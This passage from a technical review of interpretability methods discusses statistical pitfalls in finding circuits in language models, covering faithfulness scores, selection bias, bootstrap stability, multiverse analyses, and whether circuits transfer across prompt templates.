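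One suggestion in the discussion below the research note is to report the variance beside the mean and check how much of it a suspected factor explains. Suppose a head's effect averages 1.2 when the subject comes first and 0 when it comes second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. In an even mix, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, so name order explains 80% of the variance. The discussion also includes a warning against testing many possible factors after seeing the results, or removing prompts until the variance is small. Both make it easy to find a pattern that is due to chance.

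### Helping the task or matching the model

Whether a faithfulness of 1.3 is better than 0.9 depends on the purpose of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use faithfulness for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model do the task, and others want every component that affects the result, including those that make it worse. MIB has a separate score for each goal:

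- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. The best value is 0.

Both scores cover ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and estimate the area between neighboring sizes with straight lines. Researchers can therefore use the scores to compare methods for finding circuits, and the result doesn't depend on where they set the threshold for including a connection.

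Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size up to 50%, and another's have 0.9. Both must score 1 at 100%, where the circuit is the full model. The first method has the better CPR (about 1.22, against 0.92), and the second has the better CMD (about 0.07, against 0.22). The first method's circuits probably leave out components that work against the right answer. Leaving them out would help improve the model's performance, but it makes the circuit a worse description of what the model does.

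Each score is an area computed over the proportion of connections on a linear scale, so circuits with more than 50% of the connections get half the weight, and those with less than 10% get only a tenth. Those small circuits are the ones people could hope to understand, so faithfulness at each size is worth reporting too. CMD also can't detect opposite errors on different pairs if averaging the logit differences cancels them out.

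### What to report

Normalized scores are useful summaries as long as readers can also see what went into them. *LiMA* (2026), a paper on mediation by molecules in the body, likewise recommends looking at direct and indirect effects separately as well as at their ratio. For patching, a full report would include:

1. The mean raw effect of each component, in logits if the measure is logit difference, for each template and overall.
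2. The distribution of the gaps, including how many are negative or close to zero, and the number of pairs that any cutoff removes.
3. The ratio of means as the main normalized score, with the mean of ratios beside it. A large difference between them shows that the normalized effect varies with the gap.
4. The spread of the raw effects, for example the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the share of pairs on which the effect has the opposite sign to the mean.
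5. For a circuit, the sum of the absolute differences between its gaps and the model's, divided by the sum of the absolute gaps. Opposite errors cannot cancel in this score, and one small gap cannot dominate it.

For component B in the example, the report would give a mean raw effect of 0.37, a median of 0.40, a ratio of means of 0.14 and a mean of ratios of 1.07. It would list the three gaps beside these figures so that readers could see that the mean of ratios comes from a single pair.

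## Selecting components and checking that the selection is stable

After averaging each component's effect over a limited set of prompt pairs, researchers usually propose the components with the largest averages as the circuit. Each average contains some sampling error, so a component can rank highly because its error happened to be positive. A different sample of pairs, or a different but equally reasonable analysis, may produce a different circuit.

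### How ranking overstates the largest effects

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any average effect in the target population, and the measured averages differ from zero only through normally distributed sampling error. About 4.6% of the heads, or 6 or 7, will still have measured averages more than two standard errors from zero. The highest will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. A researcher who had tested only that head would get a p-value of about 0.01.

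Connections make the problem worse because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 when researchers count the queries, keys and values of each head separately. With no true effects, nearly 1,500 of these would lie beyond two standard errors, and the highest would be around 4.1. (The expected maximums assume independent errors, but the expected counts do not.)

Zhang and Nanda's rule for detecting heads (two standard deviations from the average head) selected seven heads in one of their IOI experiments. It would also select six or seven in pure noise, so the number of detected heads is not evidence in itself. The seven aren't necessarily false positives, because the rule is based on the spread between heads, and a head can be far outside that spread while its own average is very precise. Most of the seven also belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by other means.

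When the true effects differ, the top component is more likely to be a real one, but its measured effect is still too high on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns AI systems that test proposed changes and keep the best, gives a formula for the excess. If true effects and errors are both normally distributed,

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ,

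where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (2.6 for 144 heads). If true effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, then σ is 0.14 and h² is 0.5. The top head will appear to be 0.37 above the average head, and half of that lead will be error. With four times as many pairs, the apparent lead is 0.29, of which only 0.06 is error.

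Selecting components with a fixed threshold causes a similar bias. A component whose true effect equals the threshold passes half the time, and when it passes, its measured effect is on average 0.8 standard errors too high. A slightly harmful component can also look helpful. If its true effect is −0.1 and the standard error is 0.1, its measured effect is positive in 16% of samples, and the average across those samples is about +0.05.

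In practice, a few heads usually have large effects and most have effects near zero, so the selection of the top heads is often reliable. For example, the large denoising effect of head 9.9 on IOI is very unlikely to be sampling error. Selection is least reliable for components near the cutoff, which often make up much of a large circuit.

### Discovery and evaluation on separate prompts

Researchers can avoid this overstatement by choosing components on one set of pairs and measuring their effects on another. The errors in the two sets are independent, so a head that ranked first by luck in the first set has no advantage in the second. In the example without true effects, the top-ranked head's average effect on new pairs would be zero.

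In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits on 1,000 prompts per task and used 200 others to measure the damage from removing them. The MIB benchmark's public leaderboard scores methods on a secret test set, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). Secrecy helps because researchers can gradually fit a method to test prompts they can see, even if they never use those prompts to find circuits.

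Using an evaluation set to choose the best candidate also biases the winner's score upward. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes this effect in leaderboards of language models. Sorting models by score favours those with lucky errors as well as those with more ability, even if the tasks are new to every model. Likewise, if researchers test ten equally good circuits on the evaluation prompts and the errors in the circuits' scores are independent, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. The errors are usually correlated because all ten circuits are tested on the same prompts, which makes the excess smaller. Researchers can remove it by testing the chosen circuit once on a third set of prompts.

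Separate prompts are easy to produce when a program generates them from templates, but hard to find when the relevant prompts are rare, such as those on which GPT-2 small fails at IOI. Splitting the prompts corrects only for sampling error, so if both halves come from the same templates and pass the same filter, they still share any bias that the templates and filter introduce.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

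Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much circuits change when the prompts do. In GPT-2 small, they first used patching to compute exactly how each connection affected individual inputs, for IOI and the task about the years of a war. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. With EAP, which estimates patching effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean.

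They then used EAP-IG to find circuits for three tasks, including a new one, subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To see the effect of sampling error, they repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets. Each was made by drawing pairs at random from the original dataset with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. They also tried new datasets of the same kind, as well as paraphrased prompts. In the table, overlap is again the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

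| What changed between circuits | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same pairs | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

New datasets gave more similar circuits than bootstrap samples did, which is odd because both should produce about the same sampling error when the datasets are of equal size. The datasets probably differed in some other way, since the error for IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 in the bootstrap experiment and only 0.15 with new data. The paraphrasing figures leave out subject-verb agreement. Over the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments include, the mean overlap under the bootstrap was only 0.43.

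The spread of the single-input effects can't explain this instability by itself. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 pairs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean, which is precise enough to identify a strong connection. The instability more likely comes from approximate scores and from connections near the cutoff, where small errors determine which ones enter the circuit. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that borderline connections may explain why some of their circuits fell into distinct groups.

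Overlap also depends on circuit size, and many of these circuits were tiny. Replacing four connections in a 20-connection circuit, such as GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, gives an overlap of 16/24, or 0.67, which is the average Méloux and colleagues found for that circuit. Replacing one connection in a seven-connection circuit, such as one of the Llama circuits, gives 0.75. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement had a perfect overlap of 1.00, but it had only one connection. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. By that standard, a seven-connection circuit would fail if one connection was typically replaced, while a 200-connection circuit would pass with 20 replaced.

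Changes in method had larger effects. On the task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG scored each connection by the median over prompts, inserted activations from the corrupted prompts, and found ten connections. Another version used the sum over prompts, inserted mean activations, and found 28. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. On IOI, one variant's circuit shared one connection with the most typical circuit, an overlap of 0.071. However, most of the IOI circuits in this comparison gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the disagreement is between circuits that explain the model's behavior poorly.

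Méloux and colleagues varied all these choices together in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits for the task about years. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. About half of those were in fewer than 10% of the circuits, while the connection from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits was in 92%. Reporting these frequencies would be more informative than reporting an average overlap, because readers could see which connections appear in nearly every circuit and which appear in only a few.

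### Agreement between components, methods and models

Larger units also make circuits look more consistent across prompts, partly because there are fewer of them to choose from. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each prompt by keeping the top 10% of components, then checked what share of these belonged to the circuits of at least half the prompts for that task. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 3.9% for single neurons.

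A scoring method can be consistent across prompts and still be wrong. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), a method that traces importance backwards through the layers. For heads and MLP layers, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. On one task, judging the truth of logical expressions, the same components recurred across prompts, but removing them did little more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition.

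The way software breaks ties can also make selections agree by accident. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers trained to predict the next step of short proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to choose between heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when they chose at random.

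For example, suppose that four heads matter in each of two models, that the two sets of four have no heads in common, and that all other heads score zero. A top-ten list then needs six heads from those tied at zero. If the program breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered heads, both lists will probably contain much the same six, for an overlap of about 6/14, or 0.43, even though no head matters in both models.

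Low overlap is less of a problem when researchers use only an average over the circuit. Saadatinia and colleagues separately checked two new draws of their prompts and found overlaps of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors built from these circuits were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

### Better scores and voting

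*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, by Wu, Tonin and Cevher, introduces a scoring method that partly remedies the effect of resampling, called conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, CEAP uses gradients from several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a connection's activation, while CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation at that step and adds up the products.

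EAP-IG and CEAP give different scores when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose it rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG gives a score of 1.0 × (1 + 5)/2 = 3. CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, because the activation changed little where the gradient was large. Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as actual patching does, but EAP-IG may not.

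CEAP and EAP-IG were tested on four models and three tasks. Each method found a circuit on each of four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task, and every pair of circuits was compared. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much, and were about as faithful. The improvement applies to new samples from one template, not to the differences between templates.

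Another approach is to keep only the components that several samples agree on. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to find connections with consistent scores, as one of three changes that together produced more faithful circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, derived a guarantee from a similar vote. Their method deletes each example with probability p, finds a circuit on the rest and repeats this many times. A component enters the final circuit if its share of the votes exceeds τ, stays out if the share against it exceeds τ, and otherwise counts as undecided. With high confidence, the decided components stay the same for any dataset that differs by at most

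r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

added, removed or replaced examples, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4.

Anani and colleagues' circuits for GPT-2 small used up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. But a guarantee that covers four changes to the examples is much weaker than stability in a new sample, where every example may change. Voting also can't correct a bias that all the samples share. If a filter has removed the prompts on which a head does harm, the head may be selected in every sample.

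### Crossing seven analysis choices

Most of these studies vary one or two choices at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, crossed seven for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale examines whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For that use, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions about the same model.

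Mahale took every option from a published implementation. A specification is one complete combination of options, and the plan contained 18,480. One of the seven ways of scoring connections crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. For each of these, a program looked for a circuit and, if it found one, produced a standard statement about where in the model the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Only 7,561 specifications produced a circuit.

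Two of these specifications, chosen at random, led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a sparse circuit mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. That is well above the 0.3% expected for random circuits of the median size (200 connections), but very low for two explanations of the same behaviour.

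The table shows how often statements still differed when both specifications used the same option for one of the choices.

| Choice held fixed | Options | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| Output measure | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of replacement activation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
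| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The output measure matters most, but most of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same one. The random sample of prompts hardly matters for coarse statements. In Mahale's experiments, new samples seldom changed a statement such as "mainly in late layers" beyond the changes that other choices already caused, though in experiments by Méloux and colleagues they often changed which connections entered a circuit.

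The "early" and "late" labels contradict each other partly because each circuit can have only one. The manual IOI circuit has important heads in both early and late layers, so a small change in the balance of connections can reverse the label even if every head in both circuits belongs there. The label also correlates with size, since most of the sparse circuits were late and most of the distributed ones were early. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still had contradictory layer labels.

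### Selection among the specifications

More than half of the specifications dropped out because no circuit met the threshold rule, which depended on the output measure. These dropouts were distributed very unevenly. In the table, comprehensiveness measures how much the behaviour degrades without the circuit, and sufficiency measures how much of the behaviour the circuit can produce alone.

| Output measure | Specifications discarded | Share of the 7,561 that remained |
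|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% | 52.2% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% | 19.4% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% | 16.8% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% | 11.6% |

Each measure had a quarter of the original specifications, but the rule left the measures unevenly represented, much as a filter for correct answers changes a population of prompts. Overall, 73.2% of the remaining pairs disagree. About 35% of the pairs use the same measure, and 59.4% of those disagree, so about 81% of the pairs with different measures must disagree. If both rates stayed the same and each measure still had a quarter of the specifications, the overall rate would be about 75%, so the imbalance probably did not inflate the main result. This estimate is rough because comprehensiveness supplies over three quarters of the pairs with the same measure.

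Several choices influence whether a specification passes the threshold rule, so passing is also a collider. In the full grid, the choice of output measure is uncorrelated with the choice of replacement activation by design. Among the specifications that passed, the two may be correlated, and some of the effect attributed to one may then be due to the other.

The 73.2% figure also excludes analysts who find no circuit. If two analysts each picked one of the 15,840 specifications at random, both would find a circuit only about 23% of the time.

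Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones. At fixed size, the discovered circuits were more stable, with 27.5% of pairs disagreeing against 42.3% for random circuits. That advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. The random circuits were more stable between 500 and 2,000 connections, and also when all sizes were pooled, where 67.7% of their pairs disagreed. Both of these results are misleading, because a random circuit of 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP layer in the model, so it always gets the same statement.

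The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it. The exact percentages also depend on how the program words its statements and on treating all specifications as equally reasonable. Each option comes from a published implementation, but an expert wouldn't necessarily choose every combination. The library also lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. Circuits with few shared connections might still do the same job, though the circuits in Mahale's study agreed on which prompts they got right only slightly more often than chance.

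### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for a finished circuit. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
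- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs and behaved as an ideal circuit should. Of the four discovered in trained models, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for Python documentation passed the minimality test. The circuits for IOI and for the years of a war failed all three tests. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the circuit for years could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

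A circuit passes each of these three tests when the data do not show a problem, so passing is easier with a small sample of prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and disabling it did more damage than disabling random connections from outside it. But damage alone is a poor guide to a circuit's quality, because disabling the IOI circuit with activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than disabling the entire model the same way, which agrees with the earlier result for all 144 heads.

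Patching a comparable random set of components helps show how much of an effect is specific to the selected ones. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) patched three selected heads to undo the influence of an answer suggested in the prompt. This reversed 17 of the 76 answers that the suggestion had changed, but patching three random heads from nearby layers reversed 10.

Comparisons with random sets also need enough draws. A circuit that beats all R random sets has a p-value of 1/(R + 1), the smallest possible. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used 20 random sets, so no p-value could be below 0.048. That is too high to remain significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. For two of the comparisons, the study increased the number of random sets to 250. The selected heads beat all 250 in both, giving corrected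 p-values of 0.048.

Shi and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 144 heads, it raises the usual cutoff from 2.0 to about 3.6 standard errors. This prevents most false positives but doesn't make the estimates of the surviving effects accurate. A weak effect passes the stricter cutoff only if random error inflates its estimate even more, so researchers still need new prompts to estimate its size.

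Another control is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations for such networks. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond.

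### Intervals that allow for repeated checking

Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for this, because each check, say after every 100 pairs, is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses anytime-valid intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value at every sample size at once.

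For scores between 0 and 1, a simple version splits the 5% error rate over all possible sample sizes, giving less to larger ones. The intervals are wide because they don't account for how much the scores vary. In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the mean. If the gambler's winnings against a value reach 20 times the original stake, the interval excludes that value. The chance of ever winning that much against the true mean is at most 1 in 20.

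Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on IOI in GPT-2 small. The 13-head circuit had an average normalized effect of 0.972. To show that the true average was at least 0.90, the betting method needed 102 pairs and the simpler method needed 1,875. To show that it was at least 0.95, the betting method needed 357 pairs, and 2,000 pairs were not enough for the simpler method.

Asiaee clipped each pair's score to between 0 and 1 before averaging, so the intervals are valid for the clipped average, which can differ from the average of the original scores.

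These intervals also need a correction when researchers scan many components and report the best. A simple bound for a fixed number of pairs requires 738 pairs to estimate one head's average clipped score to within 0.05, and 1,732 to estimate the scores of all 144 heads that closely at once. The correction is practical because the required number of pairs grows only with the logarithm of the number of heads.

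### Pre-registration and specification curves

No interval can correct for unreported choices that researchers made after seeing the results. Pre-registration limits these choices by recording the analysis plan beforehand, with a date others can check. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the thresholds and decision rules and drafted an abstract for each of the two outcomes, so that neither could later be presented as a surprise. Mahale had already seen the uneven losses under the threshold rule in a small trial and disclosed them before fixing the plan.

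Researchers can still explore before they pre-register. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automatic scores for explanations of neurons, began with a pilot on 40 neurons. The plan for extending it to 400 neurons fixed the test, gave the wording for three possible outcomes and ruled out later exclusions. In a follow-up, the verdict under the planned rule was that harm to rankings was "not shown". The paper reports this verdict and also reports that a planned analysis was not run. For a patching study, the plan could name the filter, the output measure, the cutoff and the prompts reserved for evaluation.

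When several choices are equally defensible, a specification curve shows the result for all of them. Researchers plot the specifications in order of their results and mark the options each one used in a panel underneath. In Mahale's curve, the marks for comprehensiveness form a solid band, showing the imbalance, while those for the random samples of prompts show no pattern. A study of one attention head could plot its mean effect in the same way. If the effect is positive under every output measure and corruption, the claim that the head helps does not depend on those choices.

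The curve gives each specification equal weight, so its summary depends on how finely researchers divide the options. Adding five nearly identical types of mean ablation, for example, would make the results from mean ablation look more common. Using the curve to find which options change the conclusion is therefore safer than treating the most common result as the most probable one.

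## Testing whether a mechanism holds beyond the prompts that revealed it

A circuit can replicate on new samples and under other analysis choices and still fail on a sentence with a different structure. "This circuit performs subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small" could be a claim about one sentence pattern or about English in general, and evidence for the first claim may be only weak evidence for the second. The table lists four claims, from narrowest to broadest.

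| The circuit holds for | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same template | Measure the circuit on prompts kept out of the search, including ones the model gets wrong |
| Other templates of the same task | Find the circuit on some templates and measure it on templates left out of the search |
| Related tasks | Measure the circuit on the related tasks, then disable it and compare the damage there with the damage to unrelated tasks |
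| Other models | Repeat the search in each model and check that corresponding components have corresponding effects |

The manual IOI circuit falls short of the first claim because it fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. Passing a test lower in the table doesn't guarantee passing the ones above it. For example, two models could share a circuit for one template and both use a different mechanism for another template.

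The relevant sample size also depends on the claim. Suppose a head's average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits. With 15 templates, the average over templates has a standard error of 0.4/√15, or about 0.10, and adding prompts to each template will not reduce it. This calculation assumes the templates are a random sample of the ways to express the task, though handwritten templates rarely are. By the same reasoning, a study of three models has a sample size of three for claims about models in general, however many prompts it uses.

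### Templates with almost no connections in common

Wu, Tonin and Cevher make the strongest case against general circuits in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2, then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many of their connections within a group but almost none between groups. Circuits also varied by template in IOI, in the task about the years of a war, and in Pythia-160M.

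Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can express a task in countless templates. But many templates could share a circuit. If the templates of a task fall into a few groups, as they did for subject-verb agreement, a varied set of templates could cover most of them. The argument is stronger as a warning that it is hard to predict whether a circuit will work on a new template, because nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which group the template belongs to. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

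They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Researchers could then group prompts without relying on human judgement, but "one circuit per task" would be true by definition, so no test could disprove it.

Training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero might force it to use one circuit for all templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this on existing sparse models of computer code. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but on one of the two tasks, the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased about as much. The sparser models may have had fewer parts available and reused them across tasks.

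Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a different method called ACC++. It starts from a head that attends to a particular word and looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would push that attention below a threshold. It then traces those components back in the same way. ACC++ needs only one ordinary run of the model, with no patching and no corrupted prompt, so the differences it finds between prompts can't be due to a change in corruption.

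On IOI, the circuits for single prompts formed distinct clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues found that the same head could receive different signals in different clusters, which they interpret as different ways of identifying the indirect object. When they tried IOI in four languages, the models reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. Comparing only the heads would therefore suggest one circuit for all four languages and miss the differences in signals that suggest several.

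### Different connections that do the same job

Separate searches can easily find circuits with low overlap even when the mechanism is the same. If a model can send the same information along two routes, a search method that keeps only one of them may keep a different one on each run. Makou and colleagues tested for this in their study of word frequency. They divided words into four frequency bands, added a control condition with a natural mix of words, and ran ACDC on three separate samples from each, using the same copying task throughout.

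Word frequency affected which connections ACDC selected, but most of the variation appeared without any change in frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from two samples of the same band had an overlap of 0.385. Across the five models, this difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. Without the repeated samples from the same band, the overlap of 0.366 would look like strong evidence of specialization.

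To see whether the remaining differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = mean gain on other conditions / gain on own condition.

A transfer efficiency near 1 means the added connections help in all conditions, while a value near 0 means they help only in the condition where the search found them. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 0.756 in the condition where the connections were found and 0.733 in the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections produced a gain of only 0.010. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, at 81%.

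This result depends on testing individual connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one outgoing connection in the circuit. Under that looser test, the accuracy of the common core in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points, because the test restored connections that ACDC had not selected. A circuit could then seem to transfer to a new condition because of connections that aren't part of it.

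Some of the other evidence is weaker. For all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. But two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree 82% of the time by chance. It is more informative that pairs from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band. (Mahale's IOI circuits, by contrast, agreed only slightly more often than chance, so structural differences are not always harmless.)

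Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. Except in the smallest model, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. The swap worked in later layers and never in the first three. By a late layer, the stream at the last position may already hold the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model used different mechanisms for the two bands.

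Circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. Their main test could miss advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and it did not cover specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component.

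### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

Word frequency is a milder change than a new sentence structure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao, applies a transfer test to larger changes. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity (two people or three in IOI), the syntax (active or passive) or the domain (names or single letters). For each pair of related variants, they measured the shortfall when one variant's circuit replaced the other's own circuit:

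shortfall on variant j = faithfulness of j's circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j.

A shortfall counted as a failure only if it exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although not every model was tested on every task. In the entity binding task, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model then names the contents of one box.

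| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits in this comparison all contained 5% of the model's connections, so size can't explain the drop in faithfulness, though it might explain the failure in the study of word frequency.

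Rai, Geva and Yao regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. A one-way failure is ambiguous because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. Three-person IOI, for example, could use the two-person mechanism plus a way to track the extra name. A reader might also reasonably call some of these variants different tasks rather than different templates for the same task.

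Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for the 43 pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for the 86 that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. Overlap alone could not reliably distinguish the first two groups.

Rai, Geva and Yao also show why testing a circuit on the same mix of templates used to find it is not enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mix of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each task's own circuit. About 28% of its connections appeared in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit was faithful to both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms. A circuit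 found on 15 templates could likewise combine parts of different mechanisms, so a claim about templates in general requires testing the circuit on templates that were not used to find it.

### Paraphrases that change little

Rewording a prompt sometimes barely changes the circuit found. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate texts, for example on how grammatical a sentence is or how similar two sentences are. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the labels for the parts of the prompt noticeably reduced the overlap. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, warn that small changes in the input data or settings can produce very different circuits.

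The findings of Feldhus and colleagues and of Wu, Tonin and Cevher are compatible if the effect of a rewording depends on what it changes. Paraphrasing "rate this sentence from 1 to 5" doesn't change the sentence being rated or the judgement required, but adding a phrase between a subject and its verb changes how the model has to find the subject. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody seems to have compared both kinds of change using the same models and search method.

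### Different mechanisms or different samples of one

To separate the two explanations, a study has to compare what circuits do as well as which connections they contain. The table lists five checks for two templates. A connection is distinctive if the search selected it for only one template.

| Check | If the circuits are samples of one mechanism | If the mechanisms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on several samples of each template | Overlap between templates is about as high as within one | Overlap between templates is clearly lower |
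| Test each circuit on the other template, keeping only its own connections | It does about as well as the other template's circuit | It does much worse, in both directions |
| Add one template's distinctive connections to the shared ones | Both templates gain about equally | Mostly its own template gains |
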